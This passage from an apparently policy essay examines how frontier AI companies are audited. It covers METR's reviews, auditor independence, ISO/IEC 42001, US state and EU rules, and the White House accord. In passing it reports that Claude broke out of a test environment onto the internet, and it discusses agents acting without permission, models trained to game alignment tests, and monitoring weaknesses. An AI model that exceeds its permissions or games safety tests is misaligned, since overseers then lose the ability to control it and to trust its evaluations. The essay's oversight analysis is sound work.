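- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything significant. This is not feasible yet either.

On this scale, even a good audit today cannot rule out deliberate deception. METR's October review relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, so the review offered little protection against deception. Employee-like access seems closer to Level 2, because researchers who can use a company's internal tools don't have to rely only on documents the company prepares for them.

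To verify a company's claim that its monitoring catches agents that access the internet without permission, an auditor would choose the tests and keep them secret enough that the company could not prepare for them. Company staff could correct factual errors in the draft report but not change its conclusions. The final report would state what the auditor had examined, at which level, and under what conditions the conclusions would no longer apply. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes between reviews. The company's board would receive the full report, as would a regulator in some cases, and the public might get a redacted one.

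To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also recommends that governments set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that inspects financial auditors, with power to withdraw accreditation. There is some reason to think this could work, because in Liu's study companies had fewer data breaches after the US body criticised their auditors and the auditors improved their testing.

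The proposal is weakest on how auditors would be paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay its own auditor, but which alternative to use is still undecided. In the Gujarat trial, paying auditors from a central fund was one of the four changes that made them more truthful.

### Is there anything to audit yet?

The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing. Financial auditors check accounts that companies prepare in a standard form, but AI companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

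This objection is strong against an audit that ends in a single verdict of "safe", but weaker against audits of narrower claims. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, how many transcripts it searched, when it discovered an incident and when it told the victim. Some of these facts are also needed to tell whether OpenAI met its own time limits for disclosure.

Cotra also argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements whose reasoning they can't see. Anthropic replies that it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. If an auditor publishes only a conclusion, other researchers can't find its mistakes or learn from its methods. But publishing the details could help competitors speed up, which would increase the risk that some of the reviews assess.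 A list of what the company withheld and why, like the one METR published in November, at least shows readers what they are taking on trust.

### Who could do the work, and who would pay?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the industry, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

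METR's record partly addresses the first point. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and reported that the company's monitoring looked weaker from the inside. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do this. Still, readers can't see any criticisms that METR chose not to make. Few people, moreover, understand these systems without having friends who build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. Anthropic says it is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

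The shortage of staff is a stronger objection. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people each reading one flagged transcript a minute would need about 14 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude to read them. An auditor who did the same would be relying on the audited company's model to identify its own misbehaviour. It would be safer to use another developer's model and to plant examples to test whether the search finds them. Reading a random sample by hand would not be enough, because it would almost certainly miss four incidents in 481 million transcripts.

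Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. But METR seems to lack a supervisor's authority, because Anthropic's promise to it is voluntary, and a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Only a law could give METR, or anyone else, a right of access that the company could not take back.

Funding independent reviews is a related problem. METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and it could test the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. Working unpaid removes one motive to please the company, but somebody else has to fund the work, and donors are unlikely to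 pay for deep audits of the whole industry.

Large companies could easily afford audits. An audit costing $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, the size at which the strictest state rules begin, and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. If all developers paid into a common fund, someone other than the audited company could choose the auditor. The fund could also pay for the same team to examine several companies in the same way. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this way in a pilot, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

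### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already buy a certificate for how they manage AI. The standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and is the AI counterpart of ISO 14001. To earn a certificate, an organisation must set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and audit itself. An outside auditor, whom the organisation chooses and pays, checks that these measures are in place and normally returns every year. A certificate usually lasts three years.

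The certificate is evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and that the company has procedures for dealing with them. It does not mean that the company's models are safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may do or how often it may fail. Auditors do not have to test models for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate. Claude's fourth break-in happened a year later, after a misconfiguration connected a test to the open internet, although Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation. The break-in is compatible with the certificate, because an organisation can make a mistake despite having sound procedures, or its procedures may not cover that mistake.

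Evidence on similar certificates is the best guide to how well the certificate predicts a company's behaviour. Workplaces with a certified safety system had somewhat fewer accidents, but plants with the environmental certificate were not reliably cleaner than others. If AI certificates follow either pattern, customers should treat one as at most a modest point in a company's favour.

### What the laws let officials see

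California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report on their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must also send California officials summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Officials therefore learn about some dangers that a review of public products would miss, but this information comes from the companies, and the law does not require an audit.

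The law does create a way to check what a company leaves out. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. An investigator could compare Anthropic's public and private reports to see whether they differed in a way that misled readers. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which gives officials a source other than the company.

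New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster reports than California, which generally allows 15 days. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The deadline starts only when a company notices the incident, so a shorter one would not have reduced the weeks that passed before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

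The EU gives officials more power to check companies' claims themselves. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Those with the most advanced models promise to send the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and detailed reports on each model. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The company selects these evaluators and would normally pay them. But under the Act, officials can also demand documents and test a model, or appoint their own experts to test it.

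The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. The usefulness of these audits will depend largely on how auditors are chosen and what they check. An auditor whom the developer hires and can replace will have a motive to be lenient, even without owning any of its shares. A developer that promised very little could also do well in an audit that checks only whether it followed its own framework.

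### What the White House accord adds

Six companies will have outside auditors sooner than that if they keep their word. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which contained four commitments and no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported, and in December it agreed deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

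| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

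Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has kept some of these promises, such as announcing its timetable. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, satisfy the promise and receive no findings for years.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Defence contractors do the same under the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, but their assessors at least work from a fixed list of security requirements. According to Anthropic, the accord lets a company partner with independent "auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from a team with access to internal systems to a consultant who reads the safety policy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments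 and could gain from stricter rules.

Even with these gaps, the accord could produce useful information. If all six companies name their auditors and describe what the auditors can see, outsiders can compare the terms, and a company that gives its auditor less access than the others will have to explain why.

### What would a false statement cost?

California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, a company that gives officials incorrect or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million,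 whichever is higher. The White House accord has no penalty.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a single $1 million fine in California would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while the largest EU fine would be $600 million. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty for a false statement would be $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. A safety claim that helped win a large contract could easily be worth more than $100,000.

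Besides a fine, a false public statement could lead to a consumer-protection case like those eight states have brought against OpenAI, and customers and staff could lose trust in the company. These consequences depend on someone discovering the truth. Audits and whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure, and raising it from 1% to 20% would increase the expected penalty as much as making the fine 20 times larger.

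### Which lessons from other industries do the AI rules apply?

| Finding from other industries | How strong is the evidence? | Which AI rules apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data should come from someone other than the firm | Strong. Engineers in Gujarat and OSHA's reviewers both found worse results than the official reports showed. | None fully. Incident reports in California, New York and the EU come from the companies. |
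| The audited firm should not choose its auditor | Fairly strong. A randomised trial supports it, but as one of four changes made together. | The EU can appoint its own experts. Illinois will require independent auditors. The accord lets companies choose. |
| False claims and bad conduct should carry penalties | Moderate. Gujarat's dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, improved most after honest audits. Responsible Care expelled nobody for ignoring its codes and did not reduce pollution. | California and New York, with small fines for a large company. The EU, with much larger ones. The accord has none. |
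| Inspectors should visit | Strong for workplace injuries, which fell by 9.4% after random inspections in California. | The EU can test models itself. Anthropic gives METR similar access voluntarily. |
| Firms should get credit for reporting their own violations | Suggestive. Self-reporting plants later had fewer toxic releases than matched plants, but the plants chose to report. | No clear equivalent. California, New York and the EU require reports of serious incidents, so filing one is not a voluntary signal. |
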